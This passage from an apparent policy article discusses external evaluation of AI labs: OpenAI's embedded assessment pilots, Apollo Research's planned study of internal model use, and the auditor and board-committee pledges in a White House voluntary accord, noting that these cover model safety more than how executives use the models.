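OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A first attempt may well need limits, and an evaluator with a narrow question and good data can learn more than one who spends a month in the building without a specific question. But thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They examine how models behave, so even if they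 fully succeeded, they would reveal little about what executives ask the models to do.

Apollo could come closest to detecting insider misuse, since it will study how models behave during internal use, and the same records might show who was using them and for what. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI has not promised to delay a model if an assessor objects.

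### The auditor in the White House accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September adds an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance at each company. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They have until the end of December 2026 to hire them.

The companies appear to have some freedom in how they meet this pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. The pilots provide independent assessments of some safety controls, but they are short research projects rather than a continuing audit of the company.

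The board committee could become a useful check on senior insiders because directors, unlike an evaluator, can dismiss a chief executive. For this to work, the auditor would need to report directly to the committee and see how executives use internal models, including any request to switch off safeguards or logging. As reported, the commitments concern the safety of the models and do not mention how the company's leaders use them.
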